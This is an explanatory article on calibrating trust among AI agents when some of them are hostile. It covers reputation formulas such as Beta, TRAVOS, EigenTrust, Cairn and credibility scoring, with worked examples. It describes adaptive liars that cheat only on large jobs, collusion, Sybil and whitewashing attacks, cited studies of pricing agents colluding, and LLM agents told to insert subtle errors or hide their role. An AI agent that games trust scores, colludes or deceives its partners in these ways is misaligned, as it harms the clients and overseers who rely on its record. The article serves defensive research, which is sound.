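# Trust calibration among AI agents when some of them are hostile

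## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions and exchanging messages. Most agents today run on a language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The agent uses the model to read documents, operate other software or place orders. Several agents that act in the same environment and respond to one another form a multi-agent system. Some of these systems have a single owner, who splits a large job among specialised agents. In others, the agents work for different people or companies, whose interests may conflict.

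Suppose a purchasing agent buys parts for a manufacturer, and four supplier agents offer the same part. Each quotes a price, describes its stock and promises a delivery date. Purchasing agents at other firms have bought from some of these suppliers and report how it went. The manufacturer's agent has to pick a supplier, decide how much to order, and decide whether to pay for an inspection. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

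### Hidden information

The purchasing agent needs to trust its suppliers only because it can't see everything they see, such as their stock. In economists' standard model of this situation, a *principal* hands a task to an *agent*, which can be a person, a firm or a program. The agent knows things the principal does not and may want something different. The *agency loss* is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

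*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the principal-agent model to language-model agents. The model distinguishes two problems for the buyer. Adverse selection, or hidden information, arises before the deal, because the supplier knows whether its parts are any good and the buyer does not. Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises after the deal, when the supplier can switch to cheaper steel without telling the buyer.

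Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why one language-model agent can't simply look inside another. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so whatever the supplier agent has read stays private unless the agent passes it on. The model's numerical parameters are hard to interpret even for someone who has them, and the other side usually can't see the reasoning a model goes through before it answers. Even if better technology made all this visible, they argue, checking would still take time and computing power, and a principal who checks every step gains little by delegating. Their argument is mainly about a supervisor and its own sub-agents, where goals conflict only if a model picks up aims that nobody gave it. The case is easier to make for agents with different owners, because the supplier's owner wants a higher price and has commercial reasons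 to keep its agent's instructions private.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, illustrates the problem of unverifiable claims with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. The seller of a good car would gladly reveal its condition, but the seller of a bad car would give the same assurance, so buyers cannot rely on either's word and good cars go unsold. AI agents pose a further problem because their owners can deploy them remotely and create or delete them easily. This is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect that by default AI agents "may garner little trust".

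### Trust, trust scores and reputation

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of "trust". *Reliability trust* is the probability, as one party judges it, that another will do something on which the first party's welfare depends. *Decision trust* is the willingness to depend on the other party in a particular situation. In Jøsang's example, nobody would climb out of a third-floor window on an old, worn rope during a fire drill, but the same person would in a real fire with no other way out. The rope is equally likely to break in both cases, but the alternatives are different. Similarly, a buyer might rate a supplier's reliability at 0.9 and readily order a box of screws from it, but refuse to order a turbine.

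*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as the belief that the other party will be honest and reliable, or will return a favour, even when it has an opportunity to gain by doing otherwise. Under this definition, a supplier's record of not cheating is weak evidence that it can be trusted if it has never had a chance to profit from cheating.

A *trust score* is a numerical estimate, kept by an agent or the system it works in, of how reliable another agent will be. Most scores express reliability trust on a scale such as 0 to 1, and a formula raises or lowers them based on observed behaviour. A *reputation* is a trust score computed from many parties' reports rather than from one's own experience alone. Jøsang points out that it makes sense to trust someone despite their bad reputation, because direct experience usually carries more weight than hearsay.

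To use another buyer's report, the purchasing agent must trust that buyer to judge suppliers, which Jøsang calls referral trust. This differs from functional trust, which is trust in the supplier to deliver. Jøsang also wants reports to rest on first-hand experience. Otherwise one buyer may repeat what a second heard from a third, and the agent may count a single late delivery three times. Even first-hand reports may not be fully independent if the buyers run the same model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices, so one poor decision tended to repeat across many of them. Reports from five such buyers may therefore be weaker evidence than five independent reports.

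### Competence and honesty

A supplier can fail because it is unable to do the job or because it doesn't intend to. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat these as separate beliefs and multiply them:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity here means that circumstances allow the job to succeed. Suppose it is 1 for two suppliers, a dishonest one with an ability of 0.95 and a willingness of 0.6, and a clumsy one with an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.95. Both score 0.57, but the buyer should treat them differently. Clearer specifications might help the clumsy supplier but would do nothing for the dishonest one, for which a penalty clause might work. The dishonest supplier's failures will also tend to occur where it gains from them, whereas the clumsy supplier's mistakes can occur anywhere.

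The economist Oliver Williamson held that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but they deny that it is. A single score, the final probability, seems to be all the buyer needs when placing one order with a supplier that has fixed habits. It is not enough once the supplier can choose when to fail, because the probability then depends on the order itself. Multiplying ability by willingness also assumes that the two are independent, yet a supplier out to cheat does more damage the more capable it is.

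### Measuring calibration

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the other agent will be in the decision at hand. Checking whether trust is calibrated requires measuring it, and asking the agent turns out to be a poor measure. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use on people in close relationships, and also observed how readily the models invested money with a partner and gave way to its arguments. The correlation between stated trust and trust in behaviour ranged from small to strongly negative. The models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) are now old, but it is easy to avoid relying on what a model says about its trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by spending instead. In its game, checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying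 on a wrong answer can be fatal. Trust is measured by how much less often a model checks than the same model does when it remembers nothing of earlier games.

With scores in hand, the usual test sets predicted against observed reliability. It needs *ground truth*, a correct answer or outcome known independently of what the agents say. Suppose the purchasing agent placed 200 orders with suppliers it scored at 0.8. If the score is calibrated, about 160 of them arrived as promised. If only 120 did, observed reliability was 0.6 and the score was too high by 0.2. The same comparison at every score level, averaged with a weight for the number of orders, gives a single figure:

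calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |sₖ − rₖ|

where nₖ is the number of orders at level k, N the total, sₖ the average score at that level and rₖ the share that went well. Add 300 orders at a score of 0.6, of which 180 went well, and the error is (200/500) × 0.2 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.08.

A score with a small calibration error can still be useless. If half of all suppliers always deliver and half never do, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. So a second test is how good the resulting decisions are. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, given the evidence so far and the steps still to come. The loss, called *decision regret*, is the expected cost of the chosen action minus that of the best one available.

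On this measure, excessive caution is also an error. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a source. The test would yield information, but paying for it would be a mistake because it would lower the team's later expected losses by only 0.046. A very reliable supplier, by contrast, may be worth inspecting if a single error would be ruinous, so the score alone does not determine what to do.

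### Why a correct average can still ruin the client

Suppose a supplier takes on 100 jobs. On 95 of them, each worth 1 to the client, it works honestly. On the other five it cheats, and each costs the client 100. Its score is 95/100 = 0.95, and that score is correct: the supplier was honest 95 per cent of the time. The client's balance is

95 × 1 − 5 × 100 = −405

The score measures how often the supplier is honest, but the client's balance also depends on which jobs the supplier does honestly. Suppose each large job earns the client 100 if the supplier does it properly and costs the client 100 if not. A client that relies on the score expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 from each large job, so it accepts all five and loses 100 on each.

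A supplier that is merely faulty, and botches 5 per cent of its jobs at random, large or small, also has a score of 0.95. If a botched small job costs 1, the client can expect 0.9 from each of the 95 small jobs and 90 from each of the five large ones, or 535.5 in all. The client's totals from the two suppliers therefore differ by 940.5, even though both suppliers have the same score and it is correct for each.

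Weighting the record by value exposes the dishonest supplier only after the damage is done. The supplier was honest on 95 units out of 595, which gives a much more alarming score of 0.16. But if the small jobs come first, it still has a perfect record under either method when it reaches the first large job, and a supplier that wants to betray its client can arrange the jobs in that order.

The client needed two numbers, one close to 1 for small jobs and one close to 0 for large ones. It would then have taken the 95 small jobs, refused the five large ones and finished 95 ahead. This is why the definition of calibrated trust refers to the decision at hand. It is hard to know which feature of a job the supplier's honesty depends on. Here it was size, but it could as easily be whether anyone inspects the goods or whether the contract is about to end.

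A cruder protection, which needs no such knowledge, is a limit on acceptable damage. Castelfranchi and Falcone include one in their model, and an agent declines any job that could exceed it, however unlikely the failure and however large the possible gain. A client that refuses any job on which it could lose more than 50 keeps its 95 from the dishonest supplier, but it gives up an expected 450 from the honest, faulty one.

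### A ladder of opponents

How much the buyer can rely on a record depends on the opponent. The table lists five kinds of opponent, each harder to deal with than the one above it.

| Opponent | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | Nothing about the trust system that affects its work | Nothing to its advantage; its errors fall where they fall |
| Static liar | The truth it conceals | Its own statements and work, by a fixed rule that ignores its score |
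| Adaptive liar | How buyers score it, from the published rule or from their reactions | When it lies, to whom and on which jobs |
| Colluding group | Whatever its members know between them | The work of several agents, and their reports about one another |
| One party with many identities | Everything its identities know, and which of them are really the same | How many seemingly independent voices there are, and how long each one lasts |

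An agent can judge a faulty agent, or a liar whose behavior doesn't change (a *static adversary*), by its track record, because its past behavior is a fair sample of its future behavior. A consistent liar can even be useful. If a supplier's yes-or-no answers about its stock are false nine times in ten, the buyer can assume the opposite and be right nine times in ten.

The adaptive liar (an *adaptive adversary*) takes this away because it chooses the sample. To do so, the supplier in the 95-and-5 calculation only needs to check the size of the job before deciding whether to cheat.

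*Collusion* means that agents coordinate, openly or tacitly, for their own gain against others' interests. Two suppliers might both keep their prices high, or a supplier and a few friendly buyers might give each other glowing reports. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic study in which pricing agents colluded. Reputation is vulnerable to collusion in a way that private experience is not, because reputation depends on other agents' reports.

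In a *Sybil attack*, one party acts through many identities that all appear independent. This resembles collusion, except that there are no partners to pay and none who might defect. The same party can also drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. Ramchurn and colleagues described this in 2004, using the example of an agent that sells poor goods, leaves as soon as it has its money, and rejoins with a clean record. A new name can cost a software agent almost nothing.

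Researchers often measure a defence by its *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the hostile agent gets the outcome it wants. That outcome might be a wrong group answer in one experiment and a completed fraud in another, so the rates are not directly comparable. They also apply only to the kind of opponent tested. A low rate against liars that don't adapt is weak evidence that the defence would work against a supplier that has studied the scoring rule first.

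## How do adaptive trust models work, and what do they assume?

An adaptive trust model is a rule that updates a trust score as new evidence comes in. "Adaptive" refers to the score, so the model may never have been tested against a liar that adapts its behavior. Most of these rules are published one-line formulas, so a supplier can usually find out how buyers will score it.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

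The purchasing agent could score a supplier by the share of its orders that went well. This works poorly for new suppliers, because the share is 1 after one good order and 0 after one bad one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start every supplier in the middle instead. With r good outcomes and s bad ones,

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A supplier without a record scores 1/2. One good order raises the score to 2/3. Seven good orders and one bad one give a score of 0.8, a little below the actual share of good orders, 0.875.

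The added 1 and 2 come from probability theory. Suppose the supplier delivers properly with some fixed probability p. The buyer doesn't know p, and before the first order it regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ

This curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the score above. The curve depends only on the two totals, so it doesn't matter whether the bad order came first or last.

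The totals don't have to be whole numbers. An order that arrives complete but late might add 0.5 to each total, and a large order can add more than a small one. The system merges several buyers' records by adding up their totals.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A supplier with seven good orders and one bad scores 0.8, and so does one with 79 good and 19 bad. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for marketplaces of software agents, adds a measure of confidence. This is the probability, under the same beta curve, that the supplier's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of its score. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.58 for the short record and 0.99 for the long one. An agent that uses TRAVOS asks others for their opinions only when its confidence from its own experience is below a set minimum.

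### Forgetting old outcomes

Suppliers change their staff, software and materials, so old orders may be poor evidence about the next one. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. The system multiplies both old totals by λ before it adds each new outcome:

after a good outcome: r ← λr + 1 and s ← λs

after a bad outcome: r ← λr and s ← λs + 1

With λ = 1 nothing fades, and with λ = 0 only the latest outcome counts.

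An exponential moving average is simpler still. It keeps a single number, T, and moves it a fixed fraction δ of the way towards the latest outcome x, which is 1 if the order went well and 0 if not:

T ← (1 − δ)T + δx

Here are the three rules applied to a supplier that delivers five good orders and then three bad ones:

| Order | Outcome | Beta, no forgetting | Beta, λ = 0.8 | Moving average, δ = 0.2 |
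|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | good | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | good | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | good | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 4 | good | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | good | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 6 | bad | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 7 | bad | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8 | bad | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

As a record grows, r + s settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 5 when λ is 0.8. The share r/(r + s) then follows the moving average exactly, with δ = 1 − λ, which is why the last two columns are close. The Beta score differs from that share only because it starts with one good and one bad outcome. The moving average doesn't record the amount of evidence, so a T of 0.8 can belong to a supplier with four orders or four hundred.

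Forgetting limits how high a score can go, even when nobody is hostile. With λ = 0.9, the total of good outcomes can never exceed 10, so a perfect supplier's score can't rise above 11/12, or 0.92. With λ = 0, the ceiling is 2/3. Forgetting also makes the score react sooner. Jøsang and Ismail give an example with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls to 0.5 only after the last bad rating, whereas with λ = 0.9 it drops below 0.5 at the seventh. But bad records fade just as fast. A supplier that had failed 25 times in a row would need only seven good orders to climb back above 0.5.

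Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use the Beta rule for today's agents. Their service, Cairn, collects agents' ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. In Cairn the evidence fades with time rather than with each new rating, and loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also pulls scores with little evidence behind them towards 0.5:

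published score = c × average + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

Here the average is the Beta score and n is the amount of evidence that hasn't yet faded. One rating of 0 for a newcomer lowers its average to 1/3, but c is only 1/4, so the published score falls from 0.5 to 0.458. A single malicious or flattering rating therefore has little effect on the score.

### Weighing other buyers' reports

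If every buyer reports truthfully and the supplier treats all buyers alike, the purchasing agent can add their totals to its own and get the same score as if it had placed all the orders itself. Teacy and colleagues state both conditions and expect both to fail in many settings, since a buyer may falsely praise a partner or criticize a competitor, and a supplier may take more care with customers it values.

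Jøsang and Ismail weight each report by the reputation of the agent that makes it. Under their formula, one good rating counts as half a rating if it comes from a buyer with a record of three good outcomes and no bad ones, and as nothing if it comes from a complete stranger. This assumes that an agent that trades honestly also reports honestly, but an agent can deserve trust in its trading (functional trust) without deserving trust in its reports (referral trust). For example, a supplier's accomplice might pay all its bills on time and lie only in its reviews.

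Another remedy is to discard reports that differ too much from the rest, which works only if a clear majority of reports are honest. TRAVOS avoids this condition by scoring each witness on the accuracy of its own past reports. Suppose a witness reports 17 good orders and one bad order with a supplier, which gives a Beta score of 0.9. TRAVOS divides the scale into five equal bands, so this score falls in the top one, from 0.8 to 1. The purchasing agent looks up the earlier occasions when this witness's reports fell in that band, and counts how its own orders with those suppliers turned out. If nine went well and one badly, the agent draws a beta curve from these ten outcomes and finds that 0.68 of the area under it lies between 0.8 and 1. The agent takes 0.68 as the probability that the new report is accurate.

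It then moves the report's average and spread 68 per cent of the way from those of a flat curve to those the buyer claimed. The flat curve represents complete ignorance and has an average of 0.5. This shrinks the 17 good orders and one bad to 5.4 good and 0.9 bad, which the agent adds to its totals. If only four of the ten earlier orders had gone well, the probability of accuracy would have been 0.002, and the report would have counted for about a hundredth of one order.

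Adjusting the spread protects against inflated numbers. A supplier with about 540 good and 280 bad outcomes has a score of 0.66. If the system just added up totals, a single invented report of 5,000 good and 5,000 bad outcomes would lower that score to 0.51. TRAVOS drastically shrinks very large totals unless the witness has been almost perfectly accurate.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated marketplace of 101 providers, whose true reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of the providers had to estimate each one's reliability from the reports of 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses inverted their reports, so a provider with a reliability of 0.9 appeared to have a reliability of 0.1. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS did better than a consumer that guessed 0.5 for every provider, and its error shrank as it gained experience of the witnesses. When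 all 20 lied, it did worse than guessing but better than a version of the Beta system that discards outlying reports.

Learning about witnesses also takes time. In another test, half the witnesses lied, and the consumer had its own experience to draw on as well but only ten past dealings with each witness. For a while it did worse than if it had ignored the witnesses. With 20 dealings, this did not happen.

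These liars were easy to learn about because each lied about every provider in the same way. TRAVOS ignores such a witness, although the consumer could gain more by reversing the witness's reports.

### A global score from everyone's opinions

A purchasing agent needs a lot of experience of its own before it can check every witness against it. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina instead combine everyone's opinions into one score for each member. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which computers, called peers, download files from one another. Some peers uploaded corrupt or mislabeled files, called decoys.

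The global scores are the solution of

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

with these symbols:

- t is the list of global scores, one for each peer. They add up to 1.
- C is a table of opinions. Its entry cᵢⱼ is the share of peer i's trust that goes to peer j. To obtain it, peer i subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from j from its satisfactory ones, replaces a negative result by 0, and divides by the sum of these figures over all peers.
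- Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying it by t gives, for each peer, the sum of everyone's opinions of it, each weighted by the global score of the peer that holds it.
- p is a list that spreads a total of 1 over a few peers that the designers trust in advance, such as the network's founders. Every other peer has a 0 in it.
- a is a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of trust that goes to the pre-trusted peers whatever anyone's experience has been.

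Because t appears on both sides of the equation, the system starts with a guess for t, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats this with the result until the scores stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

In an example with three peers, only A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2. A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to A. If the calculation starts with all the trust on A, the scores after one round are 0.2 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.16 for C. After more rounds, they settle at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

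A peer's global score is the share of time a visitor would spend there while wandering from peer to peer. The visitor usually follows the current peer's recommendations but sometimes jumps back to a pre-trusted peer. These jumps make it harder for peers that praise only one another to trap the visitor.

C's score of 0.20 is therefore its share of the network's total trust, not the fraction of its files that are good. In a network of 1,000 peers, the average share is 0.001. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that if a peer trusts two others equally, both could be excellent or both could be mediocre. They also note that a peer gives the same 0 to strangers as to peers with which it has had only bad experiences. EigenTrust scores can rank peers, but they can't be calibrated in the sense of the previous section because they don't predict how often a peer will deliver.

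EigenTrust also explicitly assumes that peers that upload good files will probably report honestly too. In its simplest test, hostile peers always uploaded fakes and did not know one another. Even when they made up most of the network, only around 10 per cent of downloads were fakes. Many of those fakes came from honest peers, which uploaded a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

### How using a score changes the evidence

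Scores influence which agents deal with each other, and so which outcomes they observe later. When Kamvar and colleagues had peers always download from the source with the highest score, that source's lead kept growing, and it would eventually have served almost every request it could answer. Newcomers had little chance to earn a score. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had peers choose sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, but with a 10 per cent chance of choosing a peer with a score of 0.

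Chard and colleagues measured a related effect in a simulation of Cairn. They compared ways of choosing an agent for a task and used F1 to measure how well the system identified liars under each. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct. It was 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent whose score was below a fixed threshold.

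The threshold stopped the liars from getting more work. This limited the harm they could do, but it also meant that nobody collected new evidence against them, and the old evidence faded. As a result, an agent that consults the system later can no longer distinguish a proven liar from an unknown agent. To keep its scores accurate, a purchasing agent has to order occasionally from a supplier it distrusts, or pay someone else to test that supplier.

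### Credit within a team of language models

When several language-model agents discuss a question and produce one answer, it is hard to tell which of them to blame if the answer is wrong. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) addresses this by dividing the credit or blame for each answer among the agents.

Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. The agents draft answers, exchange messages and possibly change their minds. A coordinator, also a language model, then receives all the answers together with the credibility scores and writes the final answer. A judge, a stronger language model, gives the final answer a reward between −1 and 1, and compares it with the correct answer where there is one. Each agent's score then changes as follows:

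new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The learning rate η sets how fast scores change. An agent's contribution is its share of the influence on the final answer, whether good or bad, and the shares add up to 1. An agent that talks the whole team into a mistake has a large contribution, so its score falls more than the others'.

If the agents don't communicate, the system can calculate their contributions with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain. For each agent, it takes every possible group of the other agents, calculates how much the reward changes when the agent's answer is added, and takes a weighted average of these changes. A team of five has 16 such groups per agent, and each additional member doubles the number. With no coordinator to write the final answer, the system converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents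 its meaning, averages the lists using the credibility scores as weights, and picks the answer closest to the average.

If the agents communicate, leaving one out would change what the others write, so the team would have to repeat the discussion for every group of agents. Instead, the judge estimates each agent's contribution from the discussion log.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' worked examples don't quite follow their formula. In one, the team answers a multiple-choice question wrongly and receives a reward of −1. Two agents with a contribution of 0.40 lose about 2 per cent of their scores, which fits the formula with a learning rate of about 0.05. But two agents with a contribution of 0 gain 2 per cent, and the score of an agent with 0.20 doesn't change. These figures fit a rule that compares each contribution with an equal share of one fifth, with a learning rate of 0.1. The agent whose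 score didn't change had given the team's wrong answer throughout, and it kept the highest score in the team because the judge rated its influence as average.

When scores change this slowly, honest agents need time to outweigh a hostile majority. In a simple weighted vote, two honest agents outweigh three liars only if each honest agent has more than 1.5 times the weight of each liar. At the rate in the example, passing that threshold would take 13 questions if every answer were wrong and the judge always blamed only the three liars, in equal shares.

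The main experiments used this line-up, with two honest agents and three instructed to insert subtle errors, all running on the same small model. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the system with the same coordinator working without credibility scores, across three models, two communication patterns and four question sets. The scores raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in one. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent for teams built on Qwen2.5, and from 23 to 43 per cent for teams built on Llama 3.2 with the agents in a chain.

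These gains are substantial, but plain majority voting did better still on the mathematics problems, even though most of the voters were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the contribution scores, which majority voting doesn't use. They also saw hostile agents occasionally switch to the correct answer, and suggest that honest agents had persuaded them or that they were hiding their role after misleading others. The hostile agents typically became easier to influence after several rounds of discussion. More determined liars might not, so the experiments are weaker evidence about hostile majorities than the number of hostile agents suggests. On four-option multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, where guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, the system stayed at around 31 per cent whether the team contained one hostile agent or four, while other methods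 never exceeded 24 per cent.

The system can override a majority because its scores depend on the judge, not on agreement among the agents. Its accuracy therefore depends on how good the judge is. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 as judge, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 teams on the mathematics problems fell by 54 per cent. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often passed code that didn't work. A single agent solved 32 per cent of these tasks before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 per cent. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then be simpler to give the judge the task.

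### A rule built to sustain cooperation

All the rules so far help an agent choose whom to believe or deal with. Emergent Trust Learning, from Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, has a different purpose. It is an add-on for agents that learn by trial and error from their own rewards, and it is meant to stop them from ruining a resource they share. After each step, the agent's trust changes by

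α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-run trust − current trust)

and always stays between −1 and 1. Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, for example how much food was left. Dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. The constants α and β set how strongly trust reacts to each, and γ sets how strongly it returns to its own long-run average.

The last term lets trust recover after a bad round, even without new support. Let α be 0.1, β 0.2 and γ 0.1, and suppose that current and long-run trust are both 0.6. A round with no support and a dissatisfaction of 1 lowers trust to 0.4. If the next round is neutral and the long-run figure has barely moved, trust rises to about 0.42. This helps partners recover from an accident or a misunderstanding, but it also benefits an opponent that cheats only occasionally.

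Trust in this model can describe the situation as a whole rather than a particular agent, so the rule can work among anonymous agents. When trust is high and conditions are stable, the agent mostly repeats what has worked. Otherwise it experiments more.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a game based on the film *The Platform*. Four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food descends from the top. Each agent may eat up to two units, so two greedy agents at the top can starve the two below. After every round the agents move to random floors. Agents with the trust rule kept their success rate above 90 per cent, while agents using two standard learning methods never reached stable cooperation. When the researchers forced all four agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the success rate rose above 90 per cent again after about 3,000 episodes.

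None of the four agents in this game was hostile. All of them used the trust rule and could learn restraint once the enforced greed ended. The recovery is evidence that such agents can rebuild trust among themselves, but not that the rule can withstand a member that prefers to take two units every time.

The researchers also tested Emergent Trust Learning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round, and mutual betrayal gives each 1. A strategy succeeded in a match if it averaged more than 2.5 points a round. The opponents included players that always cooperated, always betrayed or copied the other side's last move, and two that changed their behaviour after an opening phase. Emergent Trust Learning had the highest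 success rate of all the strategies.

### Five assumptions

These rules can be very accurate when their assumptions hold. In the simulation of Cairn, the final scores of agents that were faulty but not hostile differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Such results depend on the assumptions that behaviour is stable, someone observes outcomes correctly, reports are independent, identities persist, and a record from one task carries over to another.

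The Beta formula assumes stable behaviour because it treats the probability p as fixed. A forgetting factor relaxes this assumption slightly by letting p drift, but it still treats recent orders as a reliable guide to the next one. Buyers who pool their records also assume that a seller behaves the same way towards each of them. Teacy and colleagues write that TRAVOS takes behaviour to be constant over time and that "in many cases this is an unsafe assumption".

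Adaptive trust models assume that agents observe outcomes correctly, which is easy to overlook because no symbol in the equations represents this assumption. Suppose a supplier delivers good parts 70 per cent of the time and the buyer notices only half of the bad ones. The buyer will record a success rate of 85 per cent. More orders will make the buyer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

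Chard and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of almost 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the votes the comments had received, so at least one of the two is a poor measure of quality. A different model then rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings agreed closely with the first model's (a correlation of 0.85), though less so for comments of middling quality. However, the two models could both be wrong, and there was no ground truth to compare them with.

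A system can add up reports only if they are independent. Four good orders give a supplier a score of 5/6, or 0.83. If ten buyers each report the same four orders as their own, the system counts 40 good orders and the score rises to 41/42, or 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail state this condition and rule out counting the same feedback twice, but their formula can't detect double counting. Cairn also adds up what raters submit, so its scores were reliable only while most raters were honest.

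Jøsang and Ismail's framework also explicitly assumes that identities persist. A system outside the formula authenticates every agent, and no agent can change its identity. Emergent Trust Learning doesn't need identities because it scores the situation, but an agent using it can't single out the partner that caused the trouble.

Finally, using a single score per supplier assumes that its record with screws helps predict how it will do with turbines. Teacy and colleagues recommend separate assessments for different kinds of obligation, but this leaves less evidence for each assessment. A supplier with 60 good orders and no bad ones has a Beta score of 0.98. If those orders cover 20 kinds of part, with three orders each, its score for each kind is only 0.80. A buyer with little data therefore has good reason to pool the orders, even if it suspects that the supplier's reliability varies by part.

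### Why designers accept these assumptions

Adaptive trust models make these assumptions partly because they keep the mathematics tractable. If behaviour is stable, two totals hold all the useful information in a supplier's record, and the buyer can ignore the sequence of events. If reports are independent, the buyer can merge them by addition. Without stability, the buyer would need to model how the supplier's honesty depends on its score, the size of the order and what it expects the buyer to do next. Since that expectation depends on the buyer's own rule, the buyer would have to account for the rule in its predictions.

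These assumptions also did less harm in the settings for which researchers built the early systems. Jøsang and Ismail had online auctions in mind, where buyers at least saw what they received. In file sharing, a fake song wasted a few minutes, so a low average rate of fakes was a sensible goal. Kamvar and colleagues considered a peer that sends good files except for a virus every hundredth time, and stated that EigenTrust does not address this case. They thought it mattered less at the time because people mostly shared music and films, not programs. Agents that can place orders or run code do face this kind of attack.

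The designers knew about fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale failed only because the buyer became suspicious. The paper's formula would also have given those two men high scores.

Scripted liars also make testing easier, because they are simple to describe and other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. Researchers have to build a new opponent for every rule if they want one that looks for that rule's weak point. The table lists the evidence the six frameworks use and the opponents they were tested against.

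| Framework | Evidence behind the score | Opponents in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation (Jøsang and Ismail) | Ratings after each transaction | None, only preset sequences of good and bad ratings |
| EigenTrust (Kamvar and colleagues) | Satisfactory minus unsatisfactory downloads, weighted by the rater's own global score | Peers that upload fakes always or at a fixed rate, alone or in groups |
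| TRAVOS (Teacy and colleagues) | The agent's own outcomes, plus reports discounted by the witness's past accuracy | Witnesses that always invert the truth or add random noise |
| Credibility scoring (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | A judge's reward, divided according to influence on the answer | Language-model agents with instructions to insert subtle errors, which never see the contribution scores |
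| Emergent Trust Learning (Chen and colleagues) | The agent's own rewards and local signs such as the food left over | A fixed period of enforced greed; game players with fixed strategies, two of which switch after an opening phase |
| Cairn (Chard and colleagues) | Ratings from many agents, fading with time | Scripted agents that lie constantly, slander everyone, favour their own clique, or turn bad after a set number of good answers |

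No hostile agent in these tests changed its behaviour in response to its own score. Kamvar and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied how often hostile peers uploaded good files, to find the rate that did the most damage. But they changed the rate only between runs, and within a run each hostile peer kept to its rate regardless of its score.

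## How well do language-model agents judge whom to trust?

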